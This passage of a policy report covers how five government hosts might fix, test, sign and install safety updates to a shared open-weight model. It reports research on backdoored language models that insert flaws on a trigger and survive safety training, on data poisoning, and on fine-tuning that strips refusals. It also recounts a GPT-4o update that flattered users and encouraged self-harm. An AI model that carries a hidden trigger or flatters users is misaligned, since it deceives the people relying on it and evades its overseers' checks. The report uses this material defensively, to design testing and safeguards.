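| 50-token patch | 0.2 million | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

The patch did nearly as well as the ordinary adapter and slowed the model far less. A host can avoid the adapter's delay by permanently adding its numbers to the model's weights, but then has to reload the original weights file to undo the fix.

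Further training of the weights can use the same examples and the same two stages, but it can change any of the model's 70 billion parameters. This gives engineers more scope to correct the flaw, though it also makes them more likely to change something else by accident. The training needs a large cluster, because a common set-up uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, eight times the size of the released file.

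Some training aims to remove knowledge. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text and tries to leave its activity on ordinary text unchanged. Researchers have also tried teaching models false facts about dangerous procedures. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that such changes often fail to carry over to differently worded questions and can spread to related facts. Governments have another reason to avoid teaching a model false facts about a chemical, because a doctor treating a poisoning might ask the model about it.

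| Fix | Cost and speed | How a host undoes it | Main side effect | In a private copy that someone changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Almost free; minutes | Delete the text | Uneven obedience | The holder can leave it out |
| Filter | Hours to days, plus computing for every request | Switch it off | Blocks harmless requests | The holder can leave it out |
| Adapter or learned patch | Hours to days on modest hardware | Unload it | Can weaken an earlier fix | The holder can leave it out |
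| Further training | Days to weeks on a large cluster | Reload the old weights | Can change unrelated answers | Often fails within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning |
| Removing knowledge from finished weights | Days to weeks | Reload the old weights | Can damage fluency and nearby knowledge | Often fails within a few hundred steps |
| Filtering the training data | Months, because it needs a new base model | Return to an older base | Less knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Lasted up to 10,000 steps in one set of tests |

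Fixes can also interfere with each other. Arif and colleagues made one patch to reduce toxic text and another to reduce gender bias. The toxicity patch cut the toxic rate on a set of difficult prompts from 100 to 43 per cent. Averaging the two patches returned the rate to 100 per cent. Freezing the toxicity patch and training a second one to run beside it gave a rate of 83 per cent. The best compromise was to train a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with toxicity examples making up half of the second round. That nearly eliminated the measured bias, but the toxic rate rose to 58 per cent, undoing about a quarter of the first fix's improvement. The team should retest for old flaws whenever it fixes a new one.

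### How long safeguards last under fine-tuning

In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Safety training mostly teaches a model when to withhold information it already has, so later training can undo it without teaching the model anything new. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

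Hosts can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this through harmless-looking changes, and standard tests often missed it. Government C's court version, which refused fewer nerve-agent requests after training on judgments, would be a typical case.

A model that never learned the dangerous material is harder to tamper with. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data. A program first searched each document for words from a list. About 92 per cent contained too few to need further checking and went straight into the training set. A small language model could then read the rest and reject those that were about the unwanted subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second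 check and dropped every document the word search had flagged.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology that the filter targeted. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models did when the researchers added safeguards after training.

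Filtering takes little extra computing if the hosts are training a new base anyway. The small language model used 0.83 per cent as much computing as the main training. The amount it needs depends on how much text there is, not on the size of the model being trained, so for a 70-billion-parameter model the share would be nearer 0.08 per cent. But filtering cannot help the five hosts this month, because their model has already learned from the unfiltered text and its weights are public.

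Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a document containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. 300 million tokens is also only about 0.05 per cent of these models' training data. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how big an obstacle it is.

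How well filtering works also depends on the subject. In Casper and colleagues' review, it worked best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and poorly against toxicity or a failure to refuse. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. For the hosts' next base model, filtering out material on biological and chemical weapons looks worthwhile, provided the word lists cover every language in the training data. An English list would miss weapons instructions written in E's language. The hosts should also ask their own virologists to try the model, since a filter that removes weapons research will probably remove some vaccine research too.

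### Carrying a fix to the hosts' own versions

C's court version will still have the flaw after the steward corrects the official model. If W is the original weights, *c* is C's changes and *s* is the steward's fix, the official model is now W + *s*, while C is running W + *c*. C can add the fix to its own version, or add its own changes to the corrected model. Both give the same weights, W + *c* + *s*, and nobody has trained *c* and *s* to work together. The steward calculated *s* for a model that had not been trained on 10 billion tokens of court judgments, and that training may have shifted the same weights that *s* changes.

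Simple addition can transfer abilities from one release of a model to another. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.0 base model from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base. The result was often about as good as Meta's own tuned version of 3.1. Developers can also move changes from a newer release to an older one, which would help a host that isn't ready to upgrade. The tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions, but did not measure whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

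Addition works only if the two models have tables of the same size and use the same positions for the same things. Models trained separately may not, so adding row 12 to row 12 could combine unrelated numbers. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to line up the weights first, so that developers can transfer fine-tuning to a new release without more training or data. If the models have different numbers of layers, developers also need to adjust for that, for example by removing or repeating layers. According to the paper, developers should also check that the transfer has not introduced biases or errors.

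If the steward replaces the base with a different model, the hosts can reuse the training examples from earlier fixes. Arif and colleagues made patches for Llama-2 and Llama-3 using answers from Aya-23, a multilingual model, and needed only its text, not its weights. The gains were comparable to those from a reference model of the same family as the patched model. The steward should therefore keep the examples behind every fix and give hosts as many as it safely can.

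For the nerve-agent fix, though, the preference pairs contain the dangerous answers the model is supposed to avoid. The steward could share only the refusals, but Arif and colleagues found that copying safe answers without the second stage produced limited gains. C therefore has to either hand over its weights so the steward can train C's version, or accept a weaker fix and keep a filter in front of the model.

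Project Tapestry will face the same problem whenever it replaces its base model. The AI Alliance's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group* lists as open questions how national changes can survive a new base and which parts of safety belong in the base. Putting the nerve-agent refusal in the base gives every derivative a safer starting point, but a participant's later training can weaken or remove it.

An experiment submitted to the project in June shows how this might happen. jneums (2026), in *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, continued the training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Arabic Wikipedia articles. In one run, the share of harmful requests that the model seemed inclined to refuse fell from 100 to about 88 per cent, although nothing in the articles encouraged it to comply. Mixing in general English text did not restore the refusals. The evidence is thin because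 the drop was exactly one in eight, so the test may have contained only a handful of requests, and because the test compared how likely the model was to begin with a refusal or with agreement, not its full answers. Still, a host would be sensible to include safety examples in its own fine-tuning and repeat the steward's tests afterwards.

### Undoing one participant's contribution

In joint training, a participant may send the steward a change that turns out to be harmful. According to a reference document from the AI Alliance (2026), each participant in Tapestry's plan trains for hundreds or thousands of steps before sending its changes to a central coordinator.

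The coordinator can refuse a bad change before merging it. The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration of the software, includes a minimum quality score for contributions and a cap on any one participant's influence. These checks would catch a change that makes the model noticeably worse. They might miss a change that lets a hidden phrase switch off the model's refusals, because the model would perform normally until somebody used the phrase. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* has not yet settled how to weight contributions without letting one participant dominate.

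Tapestry's planners have therefore discussed keeping a versioned history of contributions. Reviewers would approve each contribution, and any could be rolled back later. According to the AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris*, Hector Liu of the K2 model project argued at the same meeting that developers must be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, in case a government later wants to remove a particular collection of documents. The history would be easy to store, since five governments that each sent one full 140-gigabyte set of changes a month would add about 8.4 terabytes a year.

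Using the history to remove a contribution is much harder once others have built on it. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and should be 10. In the first round, a faulty contribution adds 8. In each of the next two rounds, an honest participant moves the weight halfway to 10, adding 1 and then 0.5, so it reaches 9.5.

| Method | Weight after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty contribution | 9.5 |
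| Subtract the faulty 8 at the end | 1.5 |
| Go back to 0 and repeat the two honest rounds | 7.5 |

Subtracting the faulty contribution leaves the weight much further from 10 than if that contribution had never been made. The honest participant added only 1.5 because the faulty 8 had already moved the weight most of the way to 10. Without the faulty 8, the honest participant would have added 7.5. A real model has billions of weights that affect one another, so the error could be smaller or larger. The steward would therefore have to test the result as if it were a new model.

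The steward can cleanly remove a faulty contribution if it catches the problem before the next round. It restores the previous base and merges the other contributions again. It also has to restore the coordinator's internal records, because DiLoCo, the training method Tapestry builds on, carries part of each update into the next. After three monthly rounds, a clean removal means going back to the base from before the faulty contribution and asking every participant to repeat three months of training.

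Training the current model to correct the fault is cheaper than repeating the training. This is reasonable if a contribution accidentally weakened the model's refusals, because the team can measure whether they have recovered. If a participant deliberately planted a hidden trigger phrase, the team can't be sure it has found every such phrase, and repeating the training may be worth the cost.

Two other parts of Tapestry's design could complicate a rollback. The AI Alliance lists secure aggregation among the privacy techniques under consideration. This technique typically lets a coordinator see only the sum of all contributions, which protects participants' data but prevents anyone from inspecting or removing a single contribution. The AI Alliance also reported that in the September experiments, a site that lost contact with its partner kept training on the latest update it had. This keeps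 work going through a network failure, but the site might spend days building on a contribution that the others have withdrawn. Every contribution should therefore carry the version number of the base it started from, and the coordinator should reject any that started from a withdrawn version.

An inexpensive experiment could test how well rollback works. One participant would add a harmless marker to a small model, such as a fixed reply to a nonsense phrase. After three more rounds, the team would subtract that participant's contribution and compare the result with a model that never included it. If rollback works, the marker should be gone and the two models should do equally well on everything else.

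### What to test before release

Tapestry's September finding that cultural training shifted survey answers but not open-ended behaviour appears to come from the jneums experiment. The experiment compared two copies of the same model, one trained on Arabic articles about subjects such as religion, law and family, and the other on Arabic articles about neutral subjects such as weather and sport. Both copies then answered a ten-question values survey. They also wrote what they would do in everyday situations, and a program matched each reply to the closest of several listed actions.

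In the fifth of eleven runs, the copy trained on religion and law gave survey answers significantly closer to Egyptian ones than the other copy did, but neither copy's behaviour shifted in the written situations. The survey result disappeared when the experimenter downloaded a fresh set of articles. In the final run, which used four different samples of articles and a model without chat training, a smaller difference held up across the samples. The experiment still missed one of the pass marks set in advance.

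A safety team could make the same mistake if it trained and tested a fix only once and got a lucky result. It could also get an unlucky result, as happened in the eighth run. After training with one of three random starting settings, the copy given neutral articles fell from 79 to 8 per cent on a general-knowledge test and stopped refusing harmful requests altogether. A gentler training schedule prevented this in the next run. The team should train an important fix several times with different examples and settings, and then test the exact file it intends to release.

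The measured difference between the two copies also grew fivefold when the survey was given in Arabic instead of English, with the same model and articles, though the results became more variable. If a safety fix is tested only in English, it might therefore look much better or worse than it does to E's users.

A model fine-tuned for local use still needs local testing. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that models built for India aligned more closely with American culture than with Indian culture, and that regional training sometimes worsened the match. Test questions translated from English may miss what matters to local users. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues instead involved communities in evaluating models in 11 Indian languages. The five hosts could do the same by asking each government to contribute questions in its own languages.

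The release test below is a proposal for the five-host example. People who did not make the fix should run it, and the pass marks are judgement calls.

| What to test | Method | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| The reported flaw | 300 attempts with the original prompt, then reworded and translated versions | The original prompt never works |
| Similar harmful requests | 284 different prompts in each language | No more than eight harmful answers in any language |
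| Earlier flaws | Every attack on the steward's list | None works more often than before |
| General abilities | The same questions to the old and new versions, in each language | No drop of more than two percentage points |
| Needless refusals | About 590 harmless questions on nearby subjects, such as pesticides, in each language | No rise of more than three percentage points |
| Durability | Fine-tune a copy on harmless text, then repeat the safety tests | Refusals stay above the agreed minimum |
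| The complete service | Each host tries the update with its own system prompt, filter and adapter | The host finds no new problem |

Running the durability test would put the hosts ahead of most developers. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from hostile fine-tuning tests run before release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists repeating safety tests after any modification as a protection against weakened safeguards.

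The team should also let people use the new version freely for a few days, because a list of tests covers only the problems someone anticipated. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which the five hosts could do only on their own servers.

### How many prompts the test needs

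Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of a varied set of dangerous requests, and the team hopes the new version has cut this to 1 per cent. With too few prompts, the difference could easily be luck. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ is 0.05, *p*₂ is 0.01 and *p* is their average, 0.03, the number of prompts for each version is

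*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 284.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Testing in all 24 official EU languages would take about 6,800 prompts per version, or 13,600 answers for both versions. At one minute per answer, one person would need 227 hours to review them, and nobody reads all 24 languages.

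The prompts have to be different from one another, because trying one jailbreak 284 times measures only that jailbreak. Repetition is useful for the reported flaw, where the team wants to measure how often one particular prompt works. If that prompt fails in all of 300 attempts, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent.

Spreading 284 prompts across all 24 languages would save a lot of work, but it would leave only about 12 for each. If the fix had done nothing in E's language, there would still be a 54 per cent chance that 12 prompts produced no harmful answers. The team would probably report a large average improvement and miss the failure.

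Testing every language separately creates a different problem. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, a fix that works in all 24 languages will fail to show a significant improvement in about five of them. The chance of significant results in all 24 is 0.5 per cent, so a team that required them would almost never release an update.

The limit of eight harmful answers works better. If the true rate in a language is still 5 per cent, the new version has a 5 per cent chance of staying within the limit. If the rate has fallen to 1 per cent in every language, there is a 94 per cent chance that all 24 pass. This method also halves the work, because the team needs to test only the new version in each language.

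An AI judge can mark the answers quickly, but its mistakes make the test less precise. Suppose it catches every harmful answer but also marks 2 per cent of harmless ones as harmful. The old version would appear to give harmful answers 6.9 per cent of the time and the new one 3 per cent. Comparing the two would take about 480 prompts per version instead of 284. The limit of eight failures would also be too strict, since a version with a true rate of 1 per cent would appear to fail eight or nine times on average. People who speak the language should therefore check every answer the judge marks as harmful, and a sample of the rest.

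Other parts of the release test need their own sample sizes. Detecting a rise in needless refusals from 2 to 5 per cent requires about 590 harmless questions per version and language. Detecting a fall in the general ability score from 72 to 70 per cent requires about 8,000 questions per version if each version gets different questions. Far fewer are needed if both versions get the same questions, because the team can concentrate on the answers that changed.

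The team cannot do all this before releasing an emergency filter. On the first day it can run the 300 attempts and put a few hundred harmless questions through the filter in each host's main language. It can test the other languages during the 14 days before the filter expires, so that the hosts know how many ordinary requests the filter has been blocking when they decide whether to renew it.

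## Signing, releasing and installing an update

The steward's testers approve one exact set of files. A host could end up with a different set because a download failed, an employee copied the wrong folder or an attacker replaced a file during transfer, and the test results would not apply to it. Each host needs a way to recognise the approved files and a rule for how soon to install them.

### How a host recognises the approved update

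A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Altering even one of the model's 70 billion weights changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows how to make another file with the same fingerprint. A host can fingerprint all 140 gigabytes in a few minutes and compare the result with the testers' record.

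File names and labels are much less reliable than fingerprints. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative gives users a command that fetches the serving software by a label beginning with "latest". Two ministries that run this command a month apart may get different software without noticing. The hosts should therefore fingerprint everything that affects an answer, including the adapter, the filter, the serving software and the small configuration files.

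A fingerprint doesn't show who issued it, so software makers add a digital signature. The maker signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that lists the fingerprint of every file in an AI model and signs the list.

If only one person signs updates, a thief needs only that person's key to forge an update. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates that grew out of research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, lets several people share the signing. A host's computer accepts an update only if a set number of them, called the signing threshold, have signed. They sign short lists of the update's files, so nobody has to send the 140 gigabytes of files to signers in five capitals.

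| Signed list | What it contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign each of the other lists, and how many must sign | A thief with too few keys taking over the system |
| Targets | The hash and size of every approved file | Installation of an altered file |
| Snapshot | The versions of the lists that belong together | Mixing parts of different releases, such as new weights and an old adapter |
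| Timestamp | A recent, automatically signed record of the latest snapshot | An attacker hiding the existence of an update |

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected computer, but a thief can do little with it alone. The root keys should stay offline, because the framework's designers consider safe recovery nearly impossible if a thief gets enough of them. The hosts also need a trustworthy way to get the first root keys, and for five governments the simplest is probably to exchange them in person.

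A host's computer rejects any list older than the one it already has, so an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known flaw by replaying an old list. This protection could delay the technical team's return to the previous version in an emergency, because the team has to put the old weights on a new list with a higher version number and get it signed. The team should rehearse these steps before an emergency, when it will have four hours to complete them.

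The framework leaves one decision entirely to the host, which is whether to download an approved file at all.

### The key ceremony for the internet's root

The internet's domain name system has used a signing key under shared control since 2010. Its root name servers list who runs each ending, such as .com or .ch. Other servers can check signatures on the answers they receive, and every chain of signatures leads back to this one key. ICANN, a California-based nonprofit, keeps copies of the key at two sites on opposite sides of the United States.

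The organisation that prepares the material cannot sign it. According to CircleID (2023), the company Verisign prepares the next quarter's keys a month or two ahead and sends them to IANA, the part of ICANN that signs them. ICANN and Verisign staff attend the signing ceremony with outside auditors and volunteers from the internet community. The root key stays inside a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network. The device can destroy the key if somebody interferes with it, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers.

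Fourteen of these volunteers are cryptographic officers, seven for each site, and at least three from the site must be present to unlock the device. Another seven people hold what ICANN would need to recover the key from a backup, according to a speaker in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). ICANN broadcasts the signing ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) records that the keys for April to June were signed on 11 February, with the next day held in reserve.

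The reserve day is sensible. In February 2020 a ceremony was held several days late because ICANN could not open one of its safes. A cryptographic officer wrote for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that a 2025 ceremony was the first in two years to follow the script without an exception.

Changing the root key itself takes years. ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but put it off for a year because of confusing signals from the root servers (ICANN, 2018). Preparation for the next change started in 2020. A timeline on the Finnish network operators' site nog.fi shows that key holders could not travel during the pandemic, and that ICANN abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the devices were reaching the end of their life. It generated another in 2024 and began using it on 11 October 2026.

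The delay also gave other operators time to prepare. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that a server following the automatic procedure must detect a new key for at least 30 days before trusting it. Before the change, ICANN reported that over 95 per cent of the servers sending it data had adopted the new key. ICANN completed the change as planned but was still investigating reports of affected systems four days later, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

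The five hosts could copy this ceremony for their root keys, which they would use perhaps once a year, but it would be a poor way to approve safety updates. ICANN can sign next quarter's keys early, which leaves time to reschedule if someone misses a flight. The hosts can't sign a fix before someone finds the flaw, so update signers need to be able to work from their own offices at a few hours' notice.

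The hosts also have a political reason to avoid ICANN's design, in which volunteers jointly unlock a device that ICANN owns and keeps in the United States. Five governments would probably prefer five separate keys, one in each country, so that no single court or police force could seize enough of them to sign an update.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose each of five key holders has a 90 per cent chance of being able to sign within a day, and each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If these events are independent, the threshold has the following effects.

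| Signatures needed | Enough holders can sign within a day | A thief gets enough keys within a year | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 23% | Five |
| Two of five | Over 99.9% | 2.3% | Four |
| Three of five | 99% | 0.12% | Three |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.003% | Two |
| Five of five | 59% | 0.00003% | One |

Requiring three of five signatures looks best for most updates. Compared with requiring two, it lowers availability by less than one percentage point and makes theft about 20 times less likely to succeed. Requiring four would greatly reduce the already small remaining risk, but two absent officials could then hold up a repair.

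Coercion affects the choice of threshold because a powerful government can pressure others to sign a harmful update or to block a good one. A low threshold reduces the number of governments it must pressure to get a harmful update signed, while a high threshold reduces the number it must pressure to block a good one. If three of five governments must sign, it has to pressure two others in either case.

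The figures for theft are too optimistic if the keys have a common weakness. If all five governments buy the same signing device and it has a flaw, one attack may expose every key. If D and E store their keys on A's machines, A controls three signatures. The hosts should use devices from at least two manufacturers and keep each key under its own government's control.

Speed matters more for a return to the previous version, which the team has to complete in four hours. If each holder has only a 60 per cent chance of answering in that time, the team can get three signatures 68 per cent of the time and two 91 per cent of the time. Two signatures should be enough to restore a version that three holders signed earlier, or to switch on a temporary filter. A thief with two keys could then bring back an old flaw or block harmless requests, but could not install new weights, a new adapter or new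 serving software. The Update Framework supports this split by letting the main signers delegate authority over some files to a separate set of keys with its own threshold.

Replacing the root keys should take four signatures. By default, Foundries.io, which sells update software for connected devices, requires two signatures for a production update but only one for the root, according to its reference page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. That is convenient for a small company, but anyone who steals its one root key can appoint new update signers.

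The hosts should also agree on what a signature means. If it only confirms that the file is the one the board or the team approved, a government that lost the vote can sign the file and still decline to install it. If governments withhold signatures to express disapproval, signing becomes a second vote. After a 3–2 decision, all three supporters would then have to be available to sign, and the chance of getting a fix signed within a day would fall from 99 to 73 per cent.

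### When the trusted maintainer is the attacker

None of this helps much if the people who sign don't check what they sign. For years one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. Other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a second maintainer. Jia Tan then gained the right to publish releases.

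Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. The signatures were genuine because Jia Tan was an authorised signer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but few production systems.

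A second signer could have caught the backdoor by rebuilding the release package from the public code and comparing the two. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like compressed test data, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code, so the rebuilt package would have been different. A signer who checked only that Jia Tan had sent the package would have signed it too, because Jia Tan's signature was genuine.

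Weights are harder to inspect than code because the whole file is like the part of XZ Utils that nobody could read. A reviewer can ask what each line of a 40-line code change is for, but a correction to the model may shift all 70 billion weights slightly, and no reviewer can say why one of them went from 0.0131 to 0.0129.

Testing behaviour is not a full substitute. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that outsiders cannot feasibly find by sending it inputs. Their proof covers models simpler than a chatbot. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training.

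The signers can check how the steward made the weights by having another host repeat the training with the starting weights, training examples and code that the steward supplies. This takes hours for an adapter and perhaps days for a narrow correction. The two results may not match exactly, because processors add numbers in varying orders and round them differently. The engineers can use the same hardware, software and order of calculation both times to get identical files, or settle for comparing how the two versions behave.

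Repeating the training will also reproduce any backdoor hidden in the training examples, so somebody has to read the examples too. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. If 250 of 100,000 training examples were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but might not recognise it, especially if it was in a language they read poorly.

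### Late fixes and broken ones

Organisations often take weeks to install a fix after they get it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that they took about 55 days to repair half of the serious flaws on a US government list of flaws under attack. Mass attacks on such flaws typically appeared after five days. Microsoft released the relevant patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack of 2017, but Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health service organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

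The time available to install a fix is getting shorter, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Google has warned that criminals now use language models to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they repair, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report on the November 2026 outages (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

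Installing updates in a hurry can also do harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind got the update anyway, because their setting did not apply to updates of that type.

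US officials have blamed patching for some of the outages in November 2026. An internal network at the National Security Agency failed on 17 November, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after patching for recently discovered flaws in the programming language PHP. The agency said the network was offline during scheduled routine maintenance, and both accounts could be true. Clayton later said that such disruptions would continue (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also attributed some of the failures to patches for flaws that AI had found.

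The number of patches has risen. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said in the report that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without the full testing cycle.

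The evidence that haste caused the outages is weaker. Microsoft traced its 11 November failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, so a few more days of testing might not have found the defect. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Neither said it had been rushing out a security patch.

Most flaws don't justify a rushed update. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and found evidence of attacks on 1,363 of them, or 1.4 per cent. The hosts should keep their shortest deadlines for flaws that people are exploiting or could easily exploit, and allow time to test ordinary updates locally.

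A faulty model update will probably do less damage than CrowdStrike's, because a host can reload the old weights in minutes while its computers keep running. But the fault may take longer to notice because, unlike a crashed computer, a chatbot that has started giving bad advice about housing benefit still appears to be working.

### Installing by choice, by deadline or automatically

Apertus has relied on voluntary installation from the start. Under its September 2025 use policy, which a participant quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, the Swiss team was to regularly supply a file of hashes reflecting people's requests to have their data deleted. Users could apply the file as a filter to remove personal data from the model's answers, and the team strongly advised them to download and apply it every six months.

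The team could list hashes of phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The filter would hash each phone number in an answer and remove any that matched a hash on the list. But it would miss a name spelled differently, and anyone with a laptop could hash every possible Swiss phone number to find out which ones were on the list.

Ten months later, in July 2026, no filter was available. The original model's page, *Apertus*, still advised applying one every six months, beside a notice that none was provided. For version 1.5, the team relies instead on releasing new weights twice a year. Somebody who asks for deletion just after a release may wait six months for the next one, and a host that updates on its own six-month schedule could take almost six more months to install it.

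In October 2026, Swiss AI's page on Hugging Face showed about 699,000 recent downloads of the smaller model in the newer 1.5 version and 8,200 of the larger one. These counts don't show how many downloads replaced an older copy. The missing filter shows that an installation rule for hosts is not enough, and that the steward also needs a deadline for producing the fix.

A deadline can speed up installation. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to repair flaws that it listed as under attack, usually within two weeks if the flaw was recent. The security company Bitsight reported in 2024 that these agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. The order may not explain the whole difference, because the agencies may also have had better staff or simpler systems.

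#### What slow hosts cost

Suppose the steward releases a fix and hosts A to E install it after 1, 3, 7, 30 and 90 days. Multiplying each host's share of requests by its delay gives the exposure:

0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.12 × 30 + 0.08 × 90 = 13 days.

The number of flawed requests is the same as if all five hosts had waited 13 days to install the update. Hosts D and E answer only 20 per cent of requests but account for 10.8 of the 13 days, or 83 per cent. Getting E to install in 30 days instead of 90 would cut the 13 days by 4.8, compared with 0.4 for getting A to install immediately.

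| Installation rule | Delay for A, B, C, D and E, in days | Exposure | Requests on a faulty update after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 day | 100% |
| 14-day deadline, nobody refuses | 1, 3, 7, 14, 14 | 5 days | 40% |
| 14-day deadline, E refuses for 90 days | 1, 3, 7, 14, 90 | 11.1 days | 40% |
| Voluntary | 1, 3, 7, 30, 90 | 13 days | 40% |

Automatic installation is fastest, but one bad update reaches everyone, and few governments would let a foreign steward change their public services without asking. Voluntary installation lets each government choose, but an update goes uninstalled whether the government objects to it or an overworked official hasn't read the email.

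A deadline with a right to refuse is the best of the three options for the five hosts. Each host can set its computers to install a signed update at the deadline unless one of its officials cancels the installation and gives the other hosts a reason. A fix is then no longer delayed because someone forgot to install it, and the steward still has no control over any host's computers. Reasonable deadlines would be one day for an emergency filter, two days for a patch to the serving software, and 14 days for corrected weights. The software patch gets two days because the flaw it fixes becomes public 48 hours after the hosts get the patch.

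The hosts can use part of that time to limit the damage from a bad update. Each sends 5 per cent of its requests to the new weights for a day, compares complaints and refusals with those from the old version, and then moves the rest. This tests the update in every host's languages, whereas installing it in one country first would not. If A spent three days on this instead of one, exposure under the 14-day deadline would rise only from 5 days to 5.8.

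Rerouting requests across borders, as Public AI already does, could help a host that cannot install an update quickly. If A answered D's and E's requests from the day it installed the fix, exposure would fall from 13 days to 2.4 days. A would need 50% more computing capacity, and D and E would have to let A process their citizens' conversations, which their privacy laws may forbid.

The average is the right measure for a bug that leaks conversations, because the harm depends on how many people use the flawed service. But it understates the danger from a jailbreak, because somebody who wants nerve-agent instructions can try all five public chatbots and use whichever still works. However quickly A acts, that person can use the jailbreak for 90 days, until E installs the fix.

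## Handling disputed changes and forks

If E takes 90 days to install a fix because its only engineer is ill, another host can lend it an engineer. But if E's government thinks the fix is wrong, the hosts must decide whether E may refuse it. Project Tapestry has left that question open. In its plans for national versions of the model, the AI Alliance asks which parts of safety are "universal base constraints" and which are "sovereign alignment choices". No single team is responsible for the answer, because Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* assigns national alignment, release tests, the preservation of safety measures and decision rights to four different groups.

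### A common core with national layers

As a compromise, the hosts could agree on a short list of rules that bind them all, called the common core, and let each government decide the rest in a national layer.

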